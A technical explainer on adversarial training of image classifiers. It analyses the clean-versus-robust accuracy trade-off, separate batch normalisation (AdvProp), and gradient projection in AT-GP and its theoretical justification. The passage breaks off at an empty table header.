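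### What a fixed weight can't reach

Sweeping a weight doesn't necessarily trace the whole frontier, even if training always finds the exact minimum. Suppose that only three networks are possible:

| Network | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 + 1.6λ |
| B | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 + λ |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 + 0.4λ |

No network is better than another on both losses, so all three are on the frontier. B has a smaller sum than A only if λ is above ⅔, and a smaller sum than C only if λ is below ⅓. No λ meets both conditions, so B never has the smallest sum. As λ rises past ½, the network with the smallest sum changes from A to C.

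On a plot of the two losses, B lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to C, so the frontier curves inward there. If B's losses were 0.4 and 1.4, it would lie on the better side, and the weighted sum would be lowest at B for every λ between ⅓ and ⅔.

A method that recombines the two gradients at each step isn't tied to a single λ and could, in principle, converge to B. This is an advantage over a weighted sum only for someone who needs a single fixed network. Anyone else can toss a coin for each image to choose between A and C, which gives average losses of 0.5 and 1.5, both lower than B's. An attacker who can't predict the toss does no better than this average.

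There is also no good evidence that the frontier of real networks curves inward. It curves outward in Ye and colleagues' sweep. A straight line between the results for β = 3 and β = 9 predicts 48.2% robust accuracy at the clean accuracy of β = 6, but the measured value is 49.5%. However, an inward stretch would show up in a sweep only as a gap between neighbouring weights, and three settings are too few to find one. Zhang and colleagues tried ten weights on a smaller network. Their largest gap is between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, where robust accuracy rises from 26.5% to 37.7% and clean accuracy falls from 91.3% to 89.6%. The doubling of β may be enough to explain this gap.

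The three-network argument also concerns exact minima of the training losses, but real training may stop elsewhere, and the goal is accuracy on new images. Changing the loss can change the result even if the gradients are combined in the same way. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a method that gives clean and attacked images separate classes during training. When the researchers lowered the weight on robustness in TRADES to match that method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, TRADES lost nearly all its robustness to AutoAttack.

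### One set of normalisation values for two kinds of images

Part of the damage from mixing comes from batch normalisation, which many image networks use to put the values of each feature on a common scale. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, it uses averages of the mean and variance collected during training.

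Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.87. After normalisation, the clean values have a mean of −0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.53, while the attacked values have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 1.07. Neither group has the intended mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and one learned scale and shift can't correct both.

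Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, looked for this difference in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different values of the adversarial weight λ. The means and variances in the last normalisation layer changed abruptly between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, then largely overlapped from 0.1 to 1.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers. Their method, AdvProp, works as follows:

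1. Attack a clean batch, using the network with its adversarial normalisation layers.
2. Compute the clean loss with the clean layers and the adversarial loss with the adversarial ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the network, whose other weights are common to both.
4. After training, discard the adversarial normalisation layers.

Xie and colleagues tested four residual networks of 50 to 200 layers on ImageNet, with a training budget of 4/255. Compared with natural training, mixing with shared normalisation lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while mixing with separate normalisation raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Separation helped less in EfficientNets. Its benefit fell from 0.9 points in the smallest to 0.1 in one of the largest, where shared normalisation already beat natural training by 0.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because large networks learn to represent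 clean and attacked images more similarly.

These gains are in clean accuracy only, because the finished network keeps just the clean normalisation. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiment, the mixed network had 79.3% clean accuracy with the clean layers, slightly more than natural training. With the adversarial layers, it had 38.3% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, close to the 39.2% of purely adversarial training, but only 64.4% clean accuracy. The 79.3% and 38.3% are not one point on the frontier, because someone has to choose the layers before knowing whether an image has been attacked. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the same objection and proposes doing without batch normalisation.

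Xie and Yuille also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within each image and so needs no such choice. The mixed network then had 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. Its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with purely adversarial training, and its accuracy under attack was 0.2 points lower, by far the best result for simple mixing in their experiments. But they didn't report group normalisation without clean images, so some of the gain may come from the new layers rather than the mixture.

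Later work handles the choice in other ways. Wang and colleagues let the user set λ at test time, and its value also selects the normalisation. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues found in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off* (2022) that the results depend heavily on the λ values used in training, with differences of up to 11 points in clean accuracy and 22 points in robust accuracy. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) describes a method that separates the layers only during training and afterwards uses the adversarial ones for every image. In medical imaging, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) reports no significant difference in diagnostic performance between natural training and adversarial training with separate layers.

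Shared normalisation does less harm when clean and attacked images are more alike. Xie and Yuille found that at 8/255, half their usual perturbation budget, ImageNet models trained on both kinds of image withstood strong attacks even with shared layers, and they cite similar findings for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Separate layers therefore probably help less on CIFAR-10, where researchers have tested most methods for combining the two gradients.

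## How does gradient projection carry natural training into adversarial training?

A weighted sum of losses gives the clean gradient the same weight at every step, whether or not it points in a useful direction. Gradient projection makes that weight depend on how well natural and adversarial training agree. Jiang and Singh's version, AT-GP (adversarial training with gradient projection), compares each layer's natural and adversarial updates once per epoch. It uses the natural update only if the two point in broadly the same direction.

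### The algorithm

One round of AT-GP starts from a network with weights $f^{(r)}$ and goes as follows.

1. Compute the natural update $g_n = f_n - f^{(r)}$ and the adversarial update $g_a = f_a - f^{(r)}$, where $f_n$ and $f_a$ are the weights after one epoch of natural and of adversarial training.
2. In each layer $l$, compute the cosine similarity of the two updates.
3. If the cosine is positive, multiply the layer's natural update by it. Otherwise, replace the natural update with zero.
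4. Add the scaled natural update, weighted by β, and the adversarial update, weighted by 1 − β, to the starting weights.

In formulas, steps 2 to 4 are

$$c^l = \cos(g_n^l, g_a^l), \qquad g_p^l = \max(c^l, 0)\, g_n^l, \qquad f^{(r+1)} = f^{(r)} + \beta\, g_p + (1-\beta)\, g_a$$

With β = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training. Jiang and Singh use β = 0.5.

The table shows an example with two layers of two weights each. The updates are the same pairs of numbers as in the earlier gradient examples. An update already points in the direction training moves the weights, so the algorithm adds it instead of subtracting it.

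| | Agreeing layer | Conflicting layer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial update | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Natural update | (3, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Cosine | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Scaled natural update | (1.8, 2.4) | (0, 0) |
| AT-GP update, β = 0.5 | (3.4, 1.2) | (2.5, 0) |
| Plain average of the two updates | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |

In the conflicting layer, AT-GP discards the natural update but still takes only half of the adversarial step. In the agreeing layer, the AT-GP update moves the weights a distance of 3 in the natural direction, exactly as far as the adversarial update alone would. The part of the adversarial update at right angles to the natural one shrinks from 4 to 2. In any agreeing layer where the two updates are equally long, AT-GP keeps the part of the adversarial update that lies in the natural direction and halves the rest.

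With this formula, natural training dominates when its update is much longer than the adversarial one. A natural update of (30, 40), for example, has the same cosine of 0.6, but its scaled version is (18, 24) and the combined update is (11.5, 12). The definition behind Jiang and Singh's theorem avoids this by projecting the adversarial update onto the natural direction, which gives (1.8, 2.4) however long the natural update is.

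### Where the idea came from

Gradient projection comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train one network without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the update to a server, which combines the updates. *Principled Federated Domain Adaptation* (Jiang, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) studies the case where the network has to work well for just one participant (the target), such as a small hospital. The target has few examples, so its update is noisy. The other participants (the sources) have plenty of data, but of a somewhat different kind, so their updates are biased.

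Their method, FedGP, projects the target's update onto the direction of each source's update, discards the result where the two conflict, and mixes what remains with the target's own update. They compared it with a plain mix of the source and target updates. The table shows average accuracy on the target's data for coloured handwritten digits (ColoredMNIST), photographs from four collections (VLCS) and wildlife photographs (TerraIncognita). The target had 0.1% of its data for ColoredMNIST and 5% for the other two.

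| Method | ColoredMNIST (%) | VLCS (%) | TerraIncognita (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's data only | 82.1 | 78.7 | 67.2 |
| Plain mix, β = 0.5 | 52.9 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| Projection, β = 0.5 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Plain mix, estimated β | 82.7 | 83.8 | 74.6 |
| Projection, estimated β | 84.1 | 83.8 | 74.4 |

At the fixed weight, projection is clearly better than the plain mix, most of all on ColoredMNIST, where the sources are badly misleading. Most of this advantage disappears in the last two rows, where the server estimates a suitable β for each source from the noise in the target's updates and their distance from the source's updates. In a separate test of the method's parts on images with added noise, projection gained up to about 15 points over the plain mix, and discarding conflicting updates usually added another 1 or 2.

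AT-GP treats clean images as the source and attacked images as the target. This setup makes low adversarial loss the goal, and any gain in clean accuracy is a by-product.

The analogy is loose in several places. The hospital is short of data, while adversarial training has an attacked version of every clean image, although robust classification may also need more images than natural classification does. Unlike the hospital's patients, the attacked images change whenever the network changes. The server compares whole updates because it receives nothing else, whereas someone training a single network could compare the two gradients after every batch. AT-GP also compares whole updates. One advantage over mixed batches is that no batch contains both clean and attacked images, so the two kinds can't distort each other's batch normalisation during training. The merged network still needs a single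 set of normalisation values at test time.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, and tested it with AutoAttack at the usual l∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| AT-GP | 84.5 | 48.3 |
| AT-GP after 40 epochs of natural training | 84.9 | 48.3 |

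The method adds little training time. On one A100 graphics processor, an epoch of adversarial training took 78 seconds, the additional natural epoch took 6 seconds, and combining the updates took 0.04 seconds. Over the 80 epochs that Jiang and Singh use for this network, adversarial training takes about an hour and three quarters, and natural training adds about eight minutes.

Both accuracies rise, which moving along the frontier would not produce. But the gains are small: of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, projection alone leads to 30 more clean images and 90 more attacked ones being classified correctly. Jiang and Singh report the spread over repeated runs for their main results against several attacks, but not for these figures.

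*Robust Alignment* (2026) reports three runs of ordinary adversarial training with a ResNet-18, which suggest how large that spread might be. Clean accuracy was 82.92 ± 0.23% and AutoAttack accuracy was 46.74 ± 0.37%. If these are standard deviations, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 in robust accuracy. Projection's gain in clean accuracy is no larger than 0.3 points, and its gain in robust accuracy is less than twice the 0.5-point difference.

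The choice of baseline matters just as much. For a different experiment, Jiang and Singh reused another group's results for a ResNet-18 trained against l∞ attacks without projection. That network has 83.7% accuracy on clean images and 48.1% under AutoAttack. AT-GP is 0.8 percentage points better on clean images and only 0.2 points better under attack.

Natural pre-training is a separate idea. Jiang and Singh argue that a network that has already learned to classify clean images has better decision boundaries, so adversarial training starts with fewer mistakes to correct. They tested this in another experiment, which used PGD in both training and testing. Starting with fifty epochs of natural training improved both the clean and robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training. AT-GP balanced the two accuracies better than adversarial training did, both with and without pre-training.

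Pre-training can therefore help without projection. In the AutoAttack table, it adds 0.4 points to AT-GP's clean accuracy and nothing to its robust accuracy. The table has no row for adversarial training with pre-training alone, so we can't tell how much of the 84.9% depends on projection. The 40 natural epochs of pre-training take about as long as three adversarial epochs.

### Shorter steps and averaged weights

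AT-GP also changes adversarial training in ways that have nothing to do with natural images. Where it drops the natural update, the new weights are

$$f^{(r+1)} = f^{(r)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_a - f^{(r)}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} f^{(r)} + \tfrac{1}{2} f_a$$

which is the midpoint between the weights before and after the adversarial epoch. If this happens in the same layer epoch after epoch, the layer's weights become a running average: half comes from the end of the latest adversarial epoch, a quarter from the end of the one before, an eighth from the one before that, and so on.

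Layers where the natural and adversarial updates agree only weakly behave almost the same way. If the two updates have equal length and a cosine of 0.2, the combined update is 53% as long as the adversarial one. Even at a cosine of 0.6, it is only 72% as long. The more layers have low or negative cosines, the more of AT-GP's effect could come from this shortening.

Averaging a network's weights is an established way to improve adversarial training. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* to reduce overfitting. Combining the predictions of several networks also reduces overfitting, but training several robust networks takes a huge amount of computation. The researchers instead averaged the weights of a single network at different points in training, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

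*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) gives the usual formula, which updates an averaged copy θ′ of the weights θ after each training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = ½ and one update per epoch, this has the same form as AT-GP in a layer without a natural update. But AT-GP starts the next epoch from the averaged weights, while the usual method stores the average separately and doesn't use it in training. Results for one therefore may not hold for the other.

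The gains from ordinary averaging can be much larger than those from AT-GP. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 51.35% to 53.98%, and its clean accuracy from 86.88% to 87.02%. These are means over three runs of a WRN-34-10, with standard errors of at most 0.2 points. AT-GP shows a similar pattern on a smaller network, with a modest gain in robust accuracy and a slight one in clean accuracy. Averaging also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by 1.2 points, but it lowered both the AutoAttack and clean accuracy of MART, another variant of adversarial training, with clean accuracy falling by more than 6 points.

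Part of the benefit of weight averaging comes late in training. Adversarially trained networks often lose robust accuracy on test images after the learning rate drops, while still improving on the training images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that averaging raised robust accuracy and held it at the higher level for about 25 epochs. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* found that averaging doesn't entirely prevent this overfitting, and that it still helps when extra training images have removed the overfitting. Jiang and Singh lower the learning rate for the last ten epochs and test the final network, so anything that steadies the weights in those epochs could raise the accuracy they measure, with or without natural training.

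A few more training runs could tell these explanations apart:

- Halve the adversarial update in every layer and leave out natural training.
- Keep an ordinary running average of the weights during adversarial training.
- Replace the natural epoch with a second adversarial epoch that sees the images in a different order. AT-GP would then still merge two networks, but neither would have trained on clean images.
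- Average the natural and adversarial updates without looking at their cosine, at several values of β.

Jiang and Singh's single-attack experiments include none of these controls. They did vary β for the full RAMP method, and 0.5 gave comparatively good clean and robust accuracy. But raising β both brings in more natural training and shortens the adversarial step, so these results can't separate the two effects.

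### Merging networks without projection

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), from another group, is the closest to the last control. It merges a naturally trained network and an adversarially trained one without comparing their directions. The two networks train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs, while a third holds a running average of both. After that, both restart from the average every five epochs. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

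| Method | ResNet-18: clean (%) | ResNet-18: AutoAttack (%) | WRN-32-10: clean (%) | WRN-32-10: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.32 | 44.37 | 87.32 | 46.11 |
| Sum of clean and adversarial losses, equal weights | 87.34 | 40.06 | 89.27 | 44.81 |
| Merged networks | 89.09 | 46.07 | 91.03 | 52.91 |

Merging beats the plain sum of losses on both measures. With a ResNet-18, it raises clean accuracy by 4.8 points over adversarial training, compared with 0.3 points for AT-GP.

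Some of the robust gain probably reflects a weak baseline. In *Robust Alignment*, ordinary adversarial training reached 46.74% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, slightly more than the merged network, and 50.96% with a WRN-28-10. But these two adversarially trained networks had only 82.92% and 87.49% clean accuracy, so the gain in clean accuracy is hard to attribute to the baseline. That gain also didn't require projection. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the method also averages weights and gives each network its own learning rate and weight decay (which keeps the weights small).

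Wang and colleagues also varied how often the networks merge, in a version with a third network trained against l2 attacks. Merging after every epoch, as AT-GP does, gave lower clean accuracy and less l2 robustness than merging every five epochs, but more l∞ robustness. Merging every seven epochs gave slightly worse results than merging every five. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks which restart too often have no time to specialise. This may be one reason why AT-GP recovers so little clean accuracy, since its natural copy trains for only one epoch before restarting from the adversarially trained network.

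### Later uses

Later experiments with the full RAMP method don't isolate the effect of projection, because RAMP also trains against attacks in other norms and pairs logits. Wang and colleagues used RAMP as a baseline. With a ResNet-18, it reached 82.0% clean accuracy and 48.3% under the l∞ version of AutoAttack, compared with 84.3% and 44.4% for adversarial training. *S2O* (2026) describes a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights and reports better union accuracy when this penalty is added to RAMP.

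Certified training, which aims for provable robustness, provides a more informative test. In its basic form, it calculates lower and upper limits for every value inside the network over all allowed changes to the image, without attacking the image. It then trains the network until the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) applies the AT-GP formulas to certified training, replacing the adversarial update with a certified one. The projection begins only after the attack budget, which grows gradually during certified training, reaches its full size.

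An experiment on CIFAR-10 measured what gradient projection adds to an otherwise identical method, using perturbation budgets of 8/255 in l∞, 0.5 in l2 and 1 in l1.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, l∞ (%) | Certified, l2 (%) | Certified, l1 (%) | Certified, all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 50.2 | 33.8 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 23.6 |
| With projection | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |

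Projection raised certified accuracy in each of the three norms, and by 2.7 points for all three together. It took about 6% of the total training time, and the results hardly changed with β. Certified accuracy rests on proofs, so these gains can't come from testing with a weak attack.

Clean accuracy, however, fell by 0.7 points. A method that carried over what a model learns about clean images in natural training would be expected to raise it. Shorter steps or averaged weights could explain a gain in robustness with a small loss on clean images at least as well, and this comparison doesn't control for them either.

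## Why should a projected update be better than the adversarial update alone?

Jiang and Singh justify gradient projection with a statistical argument. A training set is a sample, so its adversarial gradient differs from the one that unlimited images would give. Projection removes most of this sampling noise, but it also pulls the update towards the natural gradient, which points in a different direction. Their Theorem 4.5 compares the two effects. The argument comes from Jiang and colleagues' work on federated learning, where the target's update was the noisy one.

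### The error of an update

Let $g_a$ be the true adversarial gradient, meaning the one that unlimited images would give, and let $\hat g$ be the gradient that a training method actually uses. The error of the method is

$$\Delta^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_a - \hat g \rVert^2$$

averaged over possible training sets and over the weights that training passes through. It depends on two quantities:

- V, the variance, is the expected squared distance between the adversarial gradient of the training set and the true one. Twice as many images halve it.
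- B, the squared bias, is the squared distance between the natural gradient and the true adversarial gradient. More images do not remove it.

Using only the adversarial gradient gives an error of V, and using only the natural gradient gives an error of B. A weighted average of the two, with weight β on the natural gradient, has an error of $(1-\beta)^2 V + \beta^2 B$. If V and B are both 4, an equal mix has an error of 2, half that of either gradient alone. If V is 4 but B is 100, the equal mix has an error of 26, which is worse than using the adversarial gradient alone.

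If the step size μ is small enough, a single step lowers the loss on the current attacked images by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 - \Delta^2)$ on average. A smaller error Δ raises this lower bound but doesn't necessarily make the loss fall further.

Jiang and colleagues checked the error measure on small networks with one hidden layer. They made 81 pairs of synthetic datasets, varying how much the source differed from the target and how much target data there was. The errors, computed before training, mostly predicted which method would do best.

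### Why projection removes noise

The adversarial gradient of the training set is the sum of a part along the natural gradient and a part at right angles to it. Projection keeps the first part and drops the second. Mixing the projected gradient with the original adversarial gradient therefore leaves the first part unchanged and multiplies the second by 1 − β.

Nearly all the noise lies outside the direction of the natural gradient. A ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so the noise in its gradient can spread over 11 million directions. If it spreads evenly, only one part in 11 million of the variance V lies along the natural gradient. The update multiplies the rest by (1 − β)², which leaves a quarter of it when β is ½.

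But the true adversarial gradient also has a part at right angles to the natural one, and the update shrinks that too. If this part has length D, the update falls short by βD, which adds β²D² to the error. Jiang and Singh write D² as τ²B, where τ is the sine of the angle between the natural gradient and the difference $g_a - \hat g_n$. The total error of projection is then

$$\Delta^2_{GP} \approx (1-\beta)^2 V + \beta^2 \tau^2 B$$

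Subtracting this from V gives the improvement over adversarial training:

$$\Delta^2_{AT} - \Delta^2_{GP} \approx \beta(2-\beta)V - \beta^2\tau^2 B$$

It is positive when $(2-\beta)V > \beta\tau^2 B$. With β = ½, projection helps if τ²B is less than three times V.

Suppose the true adversarial gradient is (5, 0) and the natural gradient is (3, 4), in a plane within the weight space of a network with millions of weights. Projecting (5, 0) onto the natural gradient gives (1.8, 2.4). The remainder, (3.2, −2.4), has length 4, so D² is 16. Projection lowers the error from 10 to 6.5 if V is 10, but raises it from 2 to 4.5 if V is 2. It makes no difference to the error when V is about 5.3, where the noise is almost half as long as the true adversarial gradient.

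The formula is an approximation. Jiang and colleagues assume that the noise in each weight is independent and equally strong, and they replace some products of random quantities with products of averages. They also assume that the two gradients never conflict, which was nearly true in their federated experiments.

### The measured values

Jiang and Singh estimated V, B and τ while training a ResNet-18. The last three columns below are calculated from their estimates, using β = ½ for the fall in error.

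| Epoch | V | B | τ | τ²B | Fall in error | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0071 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0052 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.43 |
| 15 | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0036 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.54 |
| 20 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0038 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.54 |
| 60 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0030 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.48 |

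The recomputed falls in error agree with the published ones to within 2%, and rounding can explain the rest.

Projection's advantage depends on τ being small, which brings τ²B down to about the size of V. If τ were 1, projection would multiply the error at epoch 5 by about 3,800. Jiang and Singh mention the small τ, but they also argue that projection usually wins because, at β = ½, the coefficient of V is 0.75 and that of the bias term is only 0.25. These coefficients don't settle the matter, since B is between 15,000 and 119,000 times as large as V.

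The best weight is the one that minimises the error of projection:

$$\beta^* = \frac{V}{V+\tau^2 B}$$

It stays between 0.43 and 0.57, although V falls by a factor of about 1,900 between epochs 5 and 60. Jiang and Singh chose ½ partly because the two coefficients, β(2 − β) and β², differ most there. That reasoning is correct only if V equals τ²B, which happens to be nearly true in their measurements.

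With β = ½, the predicted error is 42% to 56% lower than that of adversarial training. V is inversely proportional to the number of training images, so by the theorem, projection should help roughly as much as doubling the training set. The measured gain of 0.9 points under AutoAttack looks modest by comparison. Raghunathan and colleagues gained 12.7 points under a weaker attack when they added ten times as many images, which is about 3.7 points per doubling if every doubling helped equally.

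### When the formula predicts help or harm

D is the length of the true adversarial gradient times the sine of its angle to the natural gradient. Projection should therefore help when data are scarce or the angle is small, and hurt when data are plentiful and the angle is large.

A fixed β becomes harmful as the data grow, because the best β shrinks. In the example with D² = 16, the best β is 0.38 when V is 10. With ten times as many images, V falls to 1 and the best β to 0.06. Keeping β at ½ would then give an error of 4.25 instead of 1. The formula implies that a lab training on millions of additional images should use much less projection than Jiang and Singh did on CIFAR-10's 50,000.

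Jiang and colleagues tested different weights in their federated setting. The target had a tenth of its labelled data from four CIFAR-10 classes, with random noise added to its images. The table gives accuracy on the target's test images.

| Weight β | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mix (%) | 61.2 | 61.1 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 29.8 | 17.7 |
| Projection (%) | 61.2 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 38.5 |

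These results fit the formulas well. The plain mix is best with almost no weight on the sources, as expected when B is much larger than V. Projection is best at an intermediate weight and fails at β = 1, where the update can move only along the sources' directions.

The formulas are a poorer fit for an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The target had 100 labelled images. When the researchers added no noise to them, the source and target data were alike, so B should have been close to zero. The formulas then give almost the same error for the plain mix and projection. But the plain mix reached 86.4% accuracy and projection only 76.3%, slightly more than the 74.0% from training on the target's data alone. With heavy noise, projection reached 62.2%, the target's data alone 57.8% and the plain mix 45.5%.

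One possible reason is that the federated method, like AT-GP, scales one update by its cosine with the other instead of computing the theorem's projection. Noise makes the adversarial update longer without aligning it better with the natural one, so the cosine falls. If V is 75 in the two-weight example, the measured adversarial gradient typically has length 10 instead of 5, and its cosine with (3, 4) is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The theorem's projection is still about (1.8, 2.4), but the algorithm adds only (0.9, 1.2). The algorithm therefore uses the natural update least when data are scarce, although under the theorem it should rely on it most in that case.

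### Why τ is so small

τ depends on the lengths of the natural and adversarial gradients as well as the angle between them. It is therefore not the sine of that angle, and a τ of 0.007 doesn't necessarily mean that the gradients almost align. For an adversarial gradient of (5, 0) and a natural gradient of (3, 4), the angle is 53° and τ is 0.89. If the natural gradient is (30, 40) instead, the angle and D stay the same, but B rises from 20 to 2,225 and τ falls to 0.085.

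If two gradients have equal length and a positive cosine c, then τ² = (1 + c)/2, so τ is at least 0.71. The measured values of τ are about a hundred times smaller, so the lengths must differ. If the angle at epoch 5 was between 45° and 90°, the natural gradient was 100 to 140 times as long as the adversarial one. A smaller ratio would require a smaller angle. For example, if the natural gradient were only twice as long, the angle would have to be under half a degree.

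A difference in units could produce such a gap. The method for estimating V uses updates from single batches, so Jiang and colleagues divide the source's whole-epoch update by the number of batches to make the two comparable. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches at Jiang and Singh's batch size of 128, so omitting this division would make the natural gradient look several hundred times too long.

The cause doesn't affect the theorem's conclusion. Scaling the natural gradient changes B and τ but not the gradient's direction, so τ²B stays the same.

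It does matter for the algorithm. Let $L_n$ and $L_a$ be the lengths of the natural and adversarial updates. Leaving noise aside, the theorem adds a vector of length $cL_a$ and the algorithm one of length $cL_n$, in the same direction. The difference adds

$$\beta^2 c^2 (L_n - L_a)^2$$

to the error. If the lengths at epoch 5 really differ as much as τ suggests, a cosine of just 0.1 gives an additional error of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 40 times V. Projection would then be far worse than adversarial training by the theorem's own measure. If the gap is only a matter of units, the additional error could be negligible. Rescaling each layer's natural update to the length of its adversarial update would remove the doubt.

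AT-GP also projects layer by layer, while the theorem treats all the weights as one long vector. This difference is harmless because choosing a separate multiple of the natural gradient for each layer can only bring the projection closer to the true adversarial gradient, and the resulting few dozen directions, one per layer, still contain almost none of the noise.

### Shrinking without natural training

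Part of the predicted gain does not come from natural images. If we replace the natural gradient with a random direction in a network with millions of weights, that direction is almost at right angles to the adversarial gradient. The projection is then close to zero, and the update is about half the adversarial gradient. The theorem still predicts a lower error whenever the squared length of the true gradient is below 3V. Halving a very noisy gradient brings it closer to the true gradient on average, but in training this is the same as halving the step size.

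Suppose V and D² are both 1, since they are roughly equal in the measurements, and the cosine between the natural and true adversarial gradients is 0.6. The squared length of the true gradient is then 1.56. The error is 1 for adversarial training, 0.64 for the halved adversarial gradient, and 0.5 for the projected update. Shrinking the adversarial gradient therefore gives almost three quarters of the projected update's improvement over adversarial training.

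The natural gradient does improve the update's direction. In this example, the adversarial gradient is typically 39° away from the true one, even if it is halved, while the projected update is 34° away. Measuring error by angle would count only this improvement, which a different step size can't reproduce. Using such a measure on Jiang and Singh's network could help separate the effect of natural training from that of shorter steps.

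### Both gradients use the same images

In federated learning, the source's data are separate from the target's, so the source's direction is independent of the noise in the target's gradient. In AT-GP, however, every attacked image is an altered copy of a clean training image, so an accident of sampling, such as too many red trucks in the training set, affects both the natural and adversarial gradients.

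The problem is visible when the attack budget is zero. The attacked images are then the clean images, so the two gradients are identical. Projecting a gradient onto itself changes nothing, so the error stays at V. But the formula gives an error of at most V/2 at β = ½. Here B equals V, and τ²B can't be larger than B, so the formula's two terms are V/4 and at most V/4.

At 8/255, the attacked images differ from the clean ones, and the two gradients probably share only part of their noise. The more noise they share, the less projection removes. A simple test would be to compute the natural update on one half of the training images and the adversarial update on the other half, then compare the result with the usual method on the same number of images.

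### A doubtful step in the convergence proof

Jiang and Singh also extend the guarantee from single steps to a whole training run. According to their result, after enough steps the gradient of the robust loss becomes small, down to a limit that depends on the largest error of any update in the run. A method with a smaller error would end closer to a point where the robust loss stops falling.

The proof adds up the progress of every step. This is straightforward in the federated version, but attacked images change along with the weights. Write $L_t(\theta)$ for the loss of weights θ on the images attacked at step t. The single-step result says how far the loss falls on one set of attacked images, from $L_t(\theta_t)$ to $L_t(\theta_{t+1})$. To connect one step to the next, Jiang and Singh assume that

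$$L_t(\theta_t) \le L_{t-1}(\theta_t)$$

In words, the loss at the current weights is no higher on fresh adversarial examples than on those from the previous step. The paper's reason is that the fresh examples come from one more step of optimisation.

With an exact attacker, the reverse is true. The adversarial loss is a maximum over all allowed changes, as in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), and the previous step's changes are still allowed, so new ones must do at least as much damage. Suppose a step lowers the loss on the old attacked images from 1.00 to 0.90, and a new attack then raises it to 0.97. The loss has really fallen by 0.03, not the 0.10 used in the proof. PGD is not an exact attacker and might sometimes find weaker examples than before, but if it did so on average, it would be a poor attack.

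A different assumption would probably repair the argument. By Danskin's theorem, the adversarial gradient is the gradient of the worst-case loss. If that gradient changes smoothly with the weights, the single-step guarantee applies to the worst-case loss, and the progress from successive steps adds up without the need to compare old and fresh examples. This assumption is restrictive, since the worst change to an image can jump when the weights move slightly. But the proof already depends on it, because a later step of the proof compares adversarial gradients at different weights as if the attacked images were the same.

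### Clean accuracy

None of this theory concerns the loss on clean images. Jiang and Singh explain good clean accuracy informally, by saying that the combined update includes parts of the natural update.

An update's inner product with the natural update measures, to first order, its progress on clean images. The table gives this inner product for each update in the earlier examples, with β = ½.

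| Natural update | Adversarial update alone | Theorem's projection | AT-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
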